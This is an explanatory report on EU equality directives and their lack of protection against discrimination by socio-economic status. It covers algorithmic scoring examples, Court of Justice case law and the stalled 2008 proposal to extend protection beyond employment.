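# Protected characteristics in EU anti-discrimination law: employment, goods and services, and the gap for socio-economic status

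## How EU equality law works and what socio-economic status means

European Union (EU) equality law forbids employers, banks, landlords and other businesses from treating people worse because of certain characteristics, such as ethnic origin or sex. Marta, an invented example, is a 57-year-old office cleaner on a low income. In one month she applies for a job with a new cleaning company, a €3,000 loan and a rented flat. Software scores each application, and she ranks near the bottom every time. If the software marked her down for her age, the EU's equality directives entitle her to a remedy against the cleaning company, but not against the bank or the landlord. If it marked her down for her ethnic origin, she is entitled to a remedy against all three. If it marked her down for being poor, the directives give her no remedy unless the scoring also disadvantages a group they protect, such as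 women.

Lawyers and computer scientists have both noticed that EU equality law omits socio-economic status. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) call it "a major concern from a social or moral point of view" that algorithmic systems work differently for people depending on their income or background, but say that EU legislation does not protect against this kind of disadvantage.

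### Treaties, Charter, directives and national statutes

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so in two Treaties. For discrimination, the key provision is Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In the EU's 2016 consolidated text, the article allows the Council, where member states' governments vote, to make laws against discrimination on a short list of grounds, provided that every government agrees and the European Parliament consents. The article does not itself prohibit discrimination.

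The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) is a bill of rights that the EU proclaimed in 2000 and that has had the same legal force as the Treaties since 2009. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on a much longer list of grounds, including social origin, property and birth. This does not settle Marta's case, because the Charter binds only some actors. According to the official explanations, reprinted on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* page, the article applies only to the EU's own institutions and to member states when they are implementing EU law. Weerts and colleagues note, however, that it can also apply directly between private parties. Even so, the Charter does not extend EU law into areas that EU law does not otherwise govern.

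Most of the detailed rules are in directives, a form of secondary law, which is the legislation that EU institutions pass under the Treaties. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, whereas a regulation, the other main type, applies directly in every member state. Four directives form the core of equality law and set minimum standards: one on racial and ethnic origin, one on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and two on sex. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Racial Equality Directive, expressly lets member states keep or introduce rules more favourable to equal treatment, and some states have used that freedom to protect people against discrimination based on poverty.

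Marta also depends on national statutes because a directive does not apply directly between two private parties. To sue a private bank, she has to rely on the national law that implements the directive and bring her case in a national court. If that court is unsure what the directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union and then decide the case in light of the answer. Marta cannot take the bank to the Court of Justice herself, but she can ask for help from her country's equality body, a public body that assists victims of discrimination and monitors equality law.

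Much of the patchiness of EU equality law comes from its history. The Rome Treaty of 1957 required equal pay for men and women largely because France was the only founding member that had legislated for it, and the others could otherwise have undercut French labour costs. According to the Council of Europe's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, EU discrimination legislation covered only sex discrimination in employment and social security until 2000. The Amsterdam Treaty, in force from 1999, gave the EU power to act on further grounds, and the EU then adopted directives one at a time, each with its own scope.

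The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members. Article 14 of the Convention prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and "other status". However, people bring complaints under the Convention against states. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) explain in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that it affects dealings between private parties only indirectly, for instance where a state has failed to protect someone from a company.

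### A protected ground in a covered area

Every claim under the directives must pass two tests. It must rest on a protected ground, a characteristic on which the law forbids worse treatment. The treatment must also fall within the material scope of the directive that protects that ground, that is, the areas of life where the directive applies.

*Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the Employment Equality Directive, prohibits age discrimination, but only in work-related areas, from recruitment and vocational training to pay, dismissal and trade union membership. A cleaning company that rejects Marta because she is 57 can be held liable under the directive, but no EU equality directive covers a landlord who rejects her for the same reason.

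The Racial Equality Directive gives ethnic origin wider protection. Besides employment, it covers social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. "Goods and services" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. The Council of the European Union's *Non-discrimination* overview lists housing and banking as examples when describing the parallel rules on sex. The combinations of ground and area differ between directives, and rules outside the equality directives, including EU legislation on consumer credit, can add protection in a single sector.

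If Marta complains only that the software marked her down for her low income, her claim would fail against both the employer and the bank, because low income is not a protected ground in EU equality law.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The directives prohibit two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than a comparable person because of a protected ground, such as when a landlord turns an applicant away because she is Roma. The comparable person can be real or hypothetical, since the definition covers how another person "would be treated" in a comparable situation. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require bad intent or, as Weerts and colleagues stress, moral wrongdoing. A scoring program that lowers a score because of ethnic origin therefore discriminates directly even if everyone who built it meant well.

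Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not objectively justified. For example, a police force might accept only recruits who are at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule does not mention sex and applies to everyone, but it excludes far more women than men. In *Kalliri*, the Court of Justice treated a height rule of this kind as a matter of indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination depends on the rule's effect, so a claimant does not have to show that anyone considered her sex.

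The available defences depend on how a court classifies the treatment. Direct discrimination is lawful only in the cases the directives list. Both the Racial Equality Directive and the Employment Equality Directive let states allow an employer to require a particular characteristic where the nature of the job genuinely requires it. That exception applies only to employment, so a bank or landlord cannot use it to justify how it treats customers or tenants. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on sex discrimination in goods and services, permits services for one sex only where there is a legitimate aim and the restriction is appropriate and necessary. Age is the least strictly protected ground. The Employment Equality Directive lets states accept differences of treatment by age for reasons of employment policy, such as a maximum recruitment age that leaves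 a reasonable working life before retirement. Marta's age claim against the cleaning company is therefore much less secure than a claim about her ethnic origin would be.

By contrast, a business can generally justify indirect discrimination if it shows that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim. The police force could argue that officers need physical strength, but it would then have to explain why it measures height when it could test strength. A court might well find the rule unnecessary for that reason. Because the outcome depends on the facts, claimants and companies will find indirect discrimination cases harder to predict than direct discrimination cases.

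Under the directives, once a claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. Statistics can help her establish those facts, but she must first suspect discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) points out that people whom an algorithm has disadvantaged may never find out. Marta has received only three polite refusals, which give her less reason to complain than a landlord's remark about Roma would.

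### What socio-economic status means

Socio-economic status is a person's social and economic position, based on income, wealth, occupation, education and family background. Marta earns little (income) and has neither savings nor a house (wealth). She cleans offices on a contract whose hours change from month to month (occupation). She left school at sixteen (education), and her mother was also a cleaner (family background). Marta ranks low on all five factors, but a person can rank high on some and low on others. For example, a junior doctor from a poor family may have a long education and a respected occupation but owe more than she owns.

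The important legal distinction is between present poverty and social origin. Present poverty concerns what a person has now, and it can change within a month if she finds better work or loses what she had. Social origin concerns the family and class she was born into, which later success cannot change. The Charter lists "social origin", "property" and "birth" as separate grounds, and national laws also differ in which grounds they protect. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (Roy, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey that lists economic vulnerability as a protected ground in France, and social origin and property as protected grounds in Slovakia. A law that covers only social origin may not protect someone whose business failed last year.

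The two also differ in how easily a business can defend using them. A lender has an obvious reason to ask whether Marta can afford the repayments, but a much weaker reason to ask what her mother did for a living. Much of the argument about whether the law should protect socio-economic status is confused because "poor" can mean either.

### How a model learns to sort people by class

Credit-scoring software can disadvantage poorer applicants even if it uses no data labelled "poor" or "working class". A bank starts with records of old loans, each marked as repaid or not. A program finds which details in those records correlate with default and builds a model that estimates how likely each new applicant is to repay. If people from Marta's district, or people with irregular hours, defaulted more often in the past, the model lowers her score. Her postcode may then serve as a proxy, a piece of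 data that correlates with a characteristic not itself used. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a system that learns to predict default from a postal code, and notes that if the code also correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin.

Systems that imitate past decisions can carry prejudice forward in the same way. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a program that an employee of a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to imitate the school's selectors. To match their earlier choices, he had to give women and non-white applicants negative weightings. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. He entered those weightings by hand, but a modern system finds such patterns itself, so its code may contain no explicit discriminatory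 rule.

Hobbies and postcodes can signal a person's socio-economic status. To test hiring systems built on language models, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) gives invented British applicants interests that suggest high status, such as polo and skiing in the Alps, or low status, such as darts and reality television. Models differ in how much they pick up such hints. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) presented three language models with patients who had the same symptoms but different ZIP codes (US postcodes). Gemini Flash reacted to the ZIP code alone, even for districts with no national reputation, whereas Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini reacted only when the text explicitly stated the patient's status. Three models are too few to explain this difference.

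A model's sensitivity to class does not always hurt the poor. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available language models on 30,000 invented college applicants and found that they consistently favoured applicants of low socio-economic status, even when academic records were equal. A loan-scoring model, however, learns from repayment records, so there is no comparable reason to expect it to favour Marta.

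Whether such sorting counts as discrimination under EU law depends on who ends up in the group. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine an electricity company that uses its data to single out people with a certain car, a certain postcode and a birth year from 1981 to 1987. In the past five years, 5% of this group disappeared owing an average of €1,000, so the company now demands a €1,000 deposit from everyone in it and €100 from their neighbours. If most of the group have dark skin, the deposit will usually be indirect discrimination unless the company can justify it. If the group matches the whole country in ethnicity, age and sex but is mostly poor, the deposit involves no protected ground, even though it falls on people who can least afford it, 95% of whom never defaulted. They concede that such a perfect match is far-fetched, since wealth and skin colour are correlated in many countries.

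## Which grounds are protected at work and which in access to goods and services

The EU's equality directives protect six grounds: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All six apply when an employer hires, pays or dismisses someone. Outside work, the directives protect people almost only on racial or ethnic origin and sex, and the protection for sex has more exceptions. The grounds that apply to a scoring system therefore depend on what the company buying it will use it for.

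### Racial or ethnic origin

The Racial Equality Directive (2000/43) has the widest material scope. Article 3(1) lists eight areas. Points (a) to (d) concern working life: access to employment and self-employment, vocational training, working conditions such as pay and dismissal, and membership of trade unions and professional bodies. Points (e) to (h) add social protection, including social security and healthcare; social advantages; education; and goods and services available to the public, including housing. The term "social advantages" comes from the EU's rules on migrant workers and includes benefits such as cheap public transport or subsidised school meals.

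The Court of Justice interprets these areas broadly. In *Maniero* (2018), it held that "education" can include a private foundation's scholarships for study abroad, and in *Slagelse* it accepted that social housing can be a service. The offer must still be open to the public. A flat advertised on a letting website meets that condition, but a spare room let to a nephew does not.

Article 3(2) of the Racial Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. It also excludes the rules on entry and residence for people from outside the EU, and any treatment that follows from their legal status. In *Kamberaj* (2012), the Italian province of Bolzano refused housing benefit to an Albanian who had lived there since 1994, because it had used up the money set aside for non-EU tenants. The Court of Justice held that the directive did not cover the refusal, because the province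 had distinguished by nationality. The tenant had to rely on a separate directive for long-term residents. Other rules protect EU citizens who move to another member state against nationality discrimination, starting with Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A landlord still may not use nationality as a pretext for discriminating by ethnic origin, but an applicant may struggle to prove the pretext.

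### Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation

Article 1 of the Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) lists these four grounds. Article 3(1) limits the directive to four areas, which match points (a) to (d) of the Racial Equality Directive almost word for word. Shops, hospitals, primary schools and landlords are outside its scope. Like the Racial Equality Directive, it also excludes nationality, under Article 3(2).

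In *Gravier* (1985), a case about nationality, the Court of Justice defined "vocational training" as any education that prepares students for a particular profession, trade or job. The directive may therefore cover a university that rejects a 50-year-old for a nursing degree because of his age.

Article 3(3) of Directive 2000/78 excludes payments from state schemes, including state social security. In *Maruko* (2008), the pension fund for German theatres had refused a survivor's pension to the registered partner of a dead costume designer, although it paid such pensions to widows and widowers. The Court treated the pension as pay rather than a state scheme payment because it derived from the designer's job, so the ban on sexual orientation discrimination could apply. The partner would have had no claim under the directive if a general state scheme had refused him the pension.

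Article 5 of the Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC) requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, such as a ramp, a modified desk or different hours, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The equality directives place no such duty on shops or landlords. Article 3(4) of Directive 2000/78/EC lets member states exempt their armed forces from the rules on disability and age.

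EU law on equality bodies follows the same boundary. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU law used to require these bodies only for racial or ethnic origin and sex. Two directives of 2024 extended their remit to the other four grounds, but only in employment, and gave member states until June 2026 to make the change. EU law now guarantees that Marta, the 57-year-old cleaner, can ask her equality body for help with an age complaint against the cleaning company, but national law determines whether she can get help with one against the landlord.

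### Sex

Four directives deal with sex discrimination. Directive 2006/54 covers employment. Article 4 requires equal pay for the same work or work of equal value, and Article 5 applies equal treatment to occupational schemes such as company pensions. Article 14(1) covers hiring, self-employment, vocational training, working conditions, and membership of trade unions and professional bodies. Under Article 2(2)(c), treating a woman worse because of pregnancy or maternity leave is sex discrimination. According to Recital 3 in the preamble, the ban also applies to discrimination arising from gender reassignment.

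Directive 2010/41 adds rules for self-employed people. Article 4(1) prohibits sex discrimination in, for example, setting up, equipping or extending a business. Article 2 also covers their spouses and recognised life partners who regularly help in the business without being employees or business partners, such as a baker's wife who serves in the shop. Article 8 requires member states to provide access to a maternity allowance that lets women in both groups stop work for at least 14 weeks.

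Directive 79/7, from 1978, covers state social security, but only for the working population, which includes jobseekers and retired or invalided workers. Article 3(1) lists the risks covered: sickness, invalidity, old age, accidents at work, occupational diseases and unemployment. The directive covers social assistance only where it supplements or replaces a scheme for one of those risks. Article 3(2) excludes survivors' benefits and most family benefits, and Article 7(1)(a) lets states keep different pension ages for men and women.

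These limits matter for people on low incomes. In *Smithson* (1992), the Court of Justice held that British housing benefit was outside Directive 79/7, even though a claimant's age or invalidity could affect the amount. It ruled the same way that year in *Jackson and Cresswell* on benefits paid to people in many different situations because their means did not cover their needs. A woman who claims that such a benefit disadvantages women cannot rely on this directive, because the benefit protects against poverty in general rather than a listed risk.

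Under Article 3(1), Directive 2004/113 applies to everyone, public or private, who provides goods or services that are available to the public and fall outside private and family life. Letting a flat is a service, although the article does not name housing. Recital 16 allows some exceptions for people who let part of their own home. For example, privacy and decency can be a legitimate reason for a woman to accept only female lodgers.

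Article 3(3) of Directive 2004/113 excludes education and the content of media and advertising, so a private school that admits only boys does not breach the directive, and neither does a magazine that demeans women. The Racial Equality Directive has no such exclusions, so a school that segregates Roma pupils can breach it. Because the advertising exclusion refers to content, it is arguable whether it covers an advertising system that shows a rental offer only to men. Article 3(4) of Directive 2004/113 excludes employment, which Directive 2006/54 covers. Article 5(2) contained an exception for insurers, which the Court of Justice struck down in *Test-Achats*.

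### Grounds and areas compared

"Yes" in the table means the directives prohibit discrimination on that ground in that area, subject to the defences they allow. The table leaves out national law and EU legislation for single sectors, such as the consumer credit rules.

| Ground | Employment | Social protection | Healthcare | Education | Goods and services | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
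| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes: 2000/43, Art. 3(1)(a)–(d) | Yes: Art. 3(1)(e) | Yes: Art. 3(1)(e) | Yes: Art. 3(1)(g) | Yes: Art. 3(1)(h) | Yes: Art. 3(1)(h) |
| Sex | Yes: 2006/54 and 2010/41 | Partly: 79/7 for listed risks, 2006/54 for occupational schemes | Yes, as a service: 2004/113 | Vocational training only: 2006/54, Art. 14(1)(b) | Yes: 2004/113, except media and advertising content | Yes, as a service: 2004/113 |
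| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes: 2000/78, Art. 3(1) | No, except occupational schemes that count as pay | No | Vocational training only: 2000/78, Art. 3(1)(b) | No | No |
| Nationality | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Socio-economic status | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The EU equality directives do not protect nationality or socio-economic status, either at work or in access to goods and services. EU citizens and many long-term residents can challenge nationality discrimination under other EU rules, but no other EU secondary law provides comparable general protection for socio-economic status.

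### Where work ends and services begin

Age, disability, religion and sexual orientation are protected only at work, so a claim on one of these grounds can depend on whether the two sides had a working relationship or one was just the other's customer. Employees clearly have a working relationship, but freelancers are harder to classify because a company that engages one is also buying a service.

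The Court of Justice considered a freelancer's claim in *TP* (C-356/21), decided in January 2023. The claimant, J.K., made trailers and promotional clips for a Polish public television company under a series of short contracts from 2010 to 2017. His last contract gave him two one-week shifts in December 2017. On 4 December he and his partner posted a Christmas music video on YouTube that promoted tolerance towards same-sex couples. Two days later the company cancelled his first shift. It then cancelled the second and gave him no further contract.

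Polish equality law let businesses choose their contractors on any basis except sex, race, ethnic origin or nationality, so it did not cover sexual orientation. J.K. sued for compensation, and the Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice whether the Employment Equality Directive allowed Poland to leave him without protection.

The Court read Article 3(1)(a), which covers access to employment, self-employment and occupation, as applying to any occupational activity, whatever its legal form, because the directive aims to remove discriminatory obstacles to earning a living. But the activity must be genuine and part of a reasonably stable legal relationship, and the directive does not cover someone who merely supplies goods or services to one or more customers. On the facts the Warsaw court described, J.K. met this test, since he did the work himself, regularly and for the same company, and earned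 at least part of his living from it.

The Court also considered the cancelled shifts under Article 3(1)(c), which covers "dismissals". That word normally applies to employees, but the Court held that a self-employed person who loses work against his will can be in a similarly vulnerable position. It rejected freedom of contract as a defence, reasoning that the ban on discrimination would have no practical effect if a company could refuse to contract with someone because of his sexual orientation.

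The judgment sets no minimum duration or share of income for a relationship to count as stable. J.K.'s case was easy because he had seven years of repeat contracts, but a freelancer with two contracts in a year will find it harder to show a stable relationship. If Marta were self-employed and cleaned the same offices for the same company every week, the company would need a legal justification for dropping her because of her age. If she instead sold the company mops and it switched to a younger shopkeeper, she would probably be a mere supplier. Couriers and drivers who get their jobs through a ranking algorithm will often be closer to the cleaner's position if they work regularly and in person.

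Different rules can also apply within the same business. A bank that offers its staff cheap mortgages is paying them in kind, so it must justify an age limit on those loans under the Employment Equality Directive. None of the equality directives requires it to justify the same limit on loans to ordinary customers.

### One scoring model for jobs and flats

Suppose a software company sells the same scoring model to a cleaning firm and to a landlord with 300 flats. The model deducts 20 points from anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, because people with such gaps have more often left jobs early and fallen behind with rent. Suppose also that 240 of 1,000 applicants have such a gap. The model marks down 60 of the 100 disabled applicants (60%) and 180 of the 900 others (20%). By sex, it marks down 170 of the 500 women (34%) and 70 of the 500 men (14%).

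The cleaning firm may have to justify both differences, because disabled applicants can rely on Directive 2000/78 and women on Directive 2006/54. It would have to show that penalising gaps is an appropriate and necessary way to find reliable cleaners. The landlord may have to justify only the difference between women and men, under Directive 2004/113. A man who spent two years in hospital because of a disability has no claim against the landlord under the directives, even though the model disadvantages disabled applicants more than women.

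The landlord could respond to this risk by telling the software company to ignore gaps for childcare. If those gaps explain most of the difference between women and men, this would largely remove the landlord's legal problem. But applicants would still lose 20 points for gaps due to illness, so disabled applicants would be no better off.

Suppose the model also deducts points from everyone over 55. The cleaning firm is then treating applicants worse directly because of their age, which is lawful only under an exception in Directive 2000/78, such as the one in Article 6 for employment policy reasons. The landlord can apply the same deduction to Marta without breaching any of the equality directives. An audit that clears the model for letting after checking only sex and ethnic origin therefore gives the cleaning firm no information about age or disability.

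National law may give Marta more protection. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 prohibits discrimination on grounds including age and disability in mass-market contracts. As passed, it generally excludes long-term lettings from this category if the landlord has 50 flats or fewer. In Germany, Marta could therefore have a claim against the landlord with 300 flats but not against one with a single building.

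### Why the lists differ

Politics largely explains why EU law protects fewer grounds in services than at work. In November 1999 the Commission proposed two directives, one on racial and ethnic origin that covered many areas of life and one on the remaining new grounds that covered only work. Three months later the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government, and other governments were keen to show that the EU opposed racism. The Council adopted the Racial Equality Directive in June 2000, unusually quickly for a law that needed unanimity. It adopted the Employment Equality Directive that November, without any rules on services.

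Outside work, the other grounds also raised more awkward practical questions for governments, such as wheelchair access to small shops, discounts for pensioners and the admission rules of religious schools. These are reasons for exceptions, but they hardly explain why a landlord should be free to turn away a tenant for being gay.

The rules on sex developed separately. An early draft of what became Directive 2004/113, on sex discrimination in goods and services, also covered the media and advertising. Media companies and advertisers protested, and the Commission removed both areas before it published its proposal in November 2003. That decision partly explains the directive's exclusions.

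### The 2008 proposal to extend four grounds beyond work

On 2 July 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close most of the remaining gap. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report on the negotiations, the directive would prohibit discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation in education, healthcare, housing, social security and other social protection, as well as in the supply of other goods and services. Most of the "no" entries for these four grounds in the table would become "yes".

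Under the Commission's 2008 text, the rules on goods and services would have applied to private individuals only when they acted professionally or commercially. Member states could also have let financial companies treat people differently by age or disability where that was a key factor in assessing risk and the companies had relevant and accurate data. Marta's landlord would have needed a justification to reject her for being 57, but her bank might still have been able to take her age into account.

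Because the proposal rests on Article 19, any one government can block it. The Parliament would also have to consent. It gave a first opinion in April 2009, under an earlier procedure that only required the Council to consult it. Since then, almost every presidency of the Council, which rotates between member states every six months, has put the proposal on the agenda. A very large majority of governments has long supported it, but a few have objected that it is legally unclear, expensive, or an intrusion into matters that belong to the member states.

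In February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, which led to protests. Devuyst (2025), a scholar of EU constitutional law, writes that the Commission saw no prospect of unanimity. Before ministers debated the proposal in June, Euronews (2025) named Czechia, Germany and Italy as the three states that still opposed the compromise text. One question at the June meeting was whether to continue working towards unanimity (Council of the EU, 2025). In a joint letter of 1 July, ministers from twelve countries asked the Commission to reconsider the withdrawal.

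The Commission changed its mind in July, when a spokesperson told Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) that the directive "would fill a major gap in the EU legislation on non-discrimination". The Commission formally confirmed the decision on 6 October by leaving the proposal off its published list of withdrawals. That December, Hadja Lahbib, the equality commissioner, explained the decision in a reply to the twelve ministers. She cited support from the Parliament and a large majority of member states, and noted that the Commission had made the proposal a priority for 2026. She did not suggest that any of the opponents had changed their position.

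Denmark, which held the presidency in the second half of 2025, tried to find out exactly what the opponents wanted. The Council of the EU's progress report of 11 November describes three main areas of disagreement:

- **Scope.** One government wanted to remove social protection and education from the directive. It also wanted to widen a clause that permits certain differences of treatment by age, so that the clause would apply to all four grounds. Denmark asked for practical examples of why anyone should need to treat people differently by sexual orientation, religion or disability.
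- **Cost.** Some governments worried about the expense of reasonable accommodation for disabled people, and one called for a new impact assessment. Others replied that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities already required such adjustments. One pointed out that the compromise text no longer contained general accessibility requirements, which made it much cheaper.
- **Regional powers.** Some governments expected difficulties where regions are responsible for the policies concerned. Two others with decentralised systems of their own said they had no such concerns.

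The cost objection is weaker than it was in 2008, since negotiators have removed the accessibility requirements and several governments have calculated that the remaining costs would be low. Supporters also have newer evidence from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which told the negotiators that discrimination was more common in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. This supports extending the legislation, but does not prove that the lack of legislation caused the difference. The objection about national powers is harder to answer with figures because it concerns who should decide on schools and welfare.

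Agence Europe reports in *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* (2025) that Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic maintained general reservations and were still blocking the proposal when ministers met on 1 December. Denmark was unable to put forward a new text. Germany opposed the directive even though its own 2006 act already covers many of the consumer contracts that the directive would reach.

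The 2026 presidencies tried again to reach agreement on the directive. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council wants to focus on fight against poverty* reports that Cyprus hoped for an agreement in the first half of the year, "Member States permitting". By the ministers' meeting of 29 June, the proposal had become an item of information under "other business" (Council of the EU, *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Social policy)*, 2026). Ireland included Council agreement on the directive among its aims for July to December (Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2026). In October the Council approved general conclusions on equality, which the Council of the EU's *Council calls for greater equality to boost EU competitiveness* (2026) presents as a way to strengthen economic growth, but they create no new rights for tenants or customers. At the start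 of December 2026 the proposal was still pending, and there was no public sign that the three governments had lifted their reservations.

Supporters could try to go ahead without the opponents. The Treaties allow at least nine member states to adopt a law through "enhanced cooperation", if the Council authorises it as a last resort and the Parliament consents. Such a directive would bind only the states that joined, so if Germany, Italy and Czechia stayed out, it would not protect disabled tenants there.

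Neither route would help someone rejected only for being poor, because the proposal does not add socio-economic status to the list of grounds.

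## Why income and social background are not on the EU list

EU equality law leaves out socio-economic status mainly because the member states have never given the EU a general power to prohibit discrimination on that ground. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists six grounds, the equality directives use the same six, and the Court of Justice does not allow national courts to add a seventh. The Charter lists social origin, property and birth, but a claimant can rely on it only where EU law already governs her case.

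### The six grounds in Article 19

The list in Article 19(1) contains no phrase such as "or other status" that would let the Council add further grounds. Even if all 27 governments wanted to stop landlords from rejecting tenants for being poor, they could not use this article. Article 19(2) provides an easier procedure for supporting measures, such as funding programmes, but only for the same six grounds.

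Governments agreed the list while negotiating the Amsterdam Treaty. In December 1996 Ireland, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft that would have covered "racial, ethnic or social origin". The text that leaders agreed in Amsterdam the following June left out the word "social". This does not prove that governments wanted to leave poorer people without protection, since they may have had other reasons for the deletion. But it is hard to argue that they overlooked class, or that a court would only be correcting an oversight if it added social origin today.

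Adding socio-economic status to Article 19 would require a Treaty amendment ratified by every member state. Even the 2008 proposal to extend four existing grounds beyond work, which needs no Treaty amendment, has been stalled for 18 years.

Other articles give the EU narrower powers. Article 157 covers equal treatment of men and women at work. Article 153 mentions combating social exclusion, the closest the Treaties come to a power over poverty, but on that subject the EU may only encourage member states to cooperate and may not harmonise their laws. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market, and the EU used it for a consumer credit rule that uses the Charter's list of grounds. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely improve how the market works, so the article suits rules for one industry better than a general ban on discrimination against poor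 people.

### Sickness and obesity

The leading cases on whether courts can add a ground concern sickness and obesity, but their reasoning applies equally to poverty.

Sonia Chacón Navas worked for Eurest, a catering company in Spain. In October 2003 the public health service certified her as unfit for work. Eurest dismissed her the following May, while she was still on sick leave. It gave no reason, but admitted that the dismissal was unlawful and offered her compensation. She wanted her job back, which Spanish law guaranteed only if the dismissal was void, for instance because it was discriminatory.

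The Madrid court hearing her claim suggested that sickness might count as a disability, since many illnesses become disabling, or, failing that, as an additional protected ground. It based the second suggestion on the Treaty's articles on discrimination and social policy, and on the draft EU constitution, which then contained the Charter's article on discrimination.

In *Sonia Chacón Navas v Eurest Colectividades SA* (2006), the Court of Justice rejected both. It defined disability as a limitation that results from an impairment, hinders someone's participation in working life and will probably last a long time. Being ill is not enough. The Court then gave three reasons for refusing to add sickness to the list:

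- No article of the Treaty prohibited discrimination because of sickness.
- Article 13 of the EC Treaty, as Article 19 was then numbered, only set out what the EU could legislate on. Since it did not mention sickness, the Council could not even have used it to pass a law on the subject.
- The general principle of non-discrimination, an unwritten rule of EU law, bound member states when they acted within the scope of EU law. But it did not allow courts to extend the directive "by analogy" beyond the grounds "listed exhaustively" in Article 1.

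These three points apply as much to low income as to sickness. The Court's press release, *The Court rules for the first time on the concept of 'disability'* (2006), covers this part of the judgment in a single sentence at the end, although it was the part that mattered for people outside the six grounds.

The second case came from Denmark. Karsten Kaltoft looked after children in his own home for the municipality of Billund for about 15 years. He was obese throughout, and for a year the municipality helped him pay for fitness sessions. In 2010, after he returned from a year's family leave, the head of the childminders made several unexpected visits to ask about his weight. That November the municipality dismissed him, saying there were fewer children to look after. He was the only childminder to lose his job. Both sides agreed that his weight had come up at a meeting about the dismissal,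 but they disagreed about how much it had influenced the decision.

Kaltoft's trade union sued, and the Danish court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law contained a general principle against discrimination because of obesity. In *Fag og Arbejde (FOA) v Kommunernes Landsforening (KL)* (2014), usually called *Kaltoft*, the Court followed its earlier reasoning and ruled that it did not. Neither the Treaties nor any directive mentioned obesity, and Article 19 could not support a measure against such discrimination.

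The Employment Equality Directive covers dismissals, so Kaltoft's complaint concerned an area where the directive applies. The Court nevertheless held that a dismissal for obesity as such fell outside the scope of EU law, and that the Charter therefore did not apply. This matters for poverty because a claimant cannot rely on the Charter's longer list of grounds merely by showing that her case is about a job.

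Neither judgment prevents member states from protecting more grounds. The Spanish provision that implemented the directive also prohibited discrimination at work because of "social status", and the Danish act covered social origin. Danish law would therefore have prohibited Billund from dismissing Kaltoft for being a labourer's son, which the directive does not prohibit.

### Generous readings of the listed grounds

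The Court often reads the existing grounds broadly, although it does not add new ones. In *Coleman* (2008), a legal secretary in London said that her employer had treated her badly because she cared for a disabled son. The Court held that the Employment Equality Directive could protect her even though she was not disabled herself. Kaltoft's claim could still succeed on the ground of disability, because the Court accepted that obesity could amount to a disability if it limited someone's ability to work over a long period, for example by reducing their mobility. The Court said it made no difference whether he had contributed to his condition.

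The Court has been stricter about combinations of grounds. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, but Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until Parris was 64. He argued that the rule discriminated against gay men of his generation. In 2016 the Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation alone or by age alone, and it refused to create a new category combining the two. The European Commission concludes in its 2026 report that neither of the two directives from 2000 provides a legal basis for recognising intersectional discrimination, in which several characteristics combine inseparably.

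The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination only as a combination of sex with other grounds that the equality directives protect, so sex combined with poverty does not count. A bank that refused loans to poor women but lent to equally poor men would still be liable for ordinary sex discrimination, because it treated the women worse than comparable men. If it refused poor applicants of both sexes, the women would need to show indirect sex discrimination.

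### Professional category

Occupation is one component of socio-economic status, and the Court has ruled on it several times. *Reflections on recent case law of the CJEU on age discrimination* (Meenan, 2024) describes two such cases from Romania. In the first, decided in 2020, a university let lecturers stay on past the retirement age of 65 only on fixed-term contracts with lower pay, unless they were qualified to supervise doctorates. The Court held that this rule distinguished by professional category and did not discriminate by age, even indirectly, so the Employment Equality Directive did not apply. But the rule did breach a separate EU agreement that protects fixed-term workers. A person without a protected ground can therefore sometimes win under another EU rule that covers her situation.

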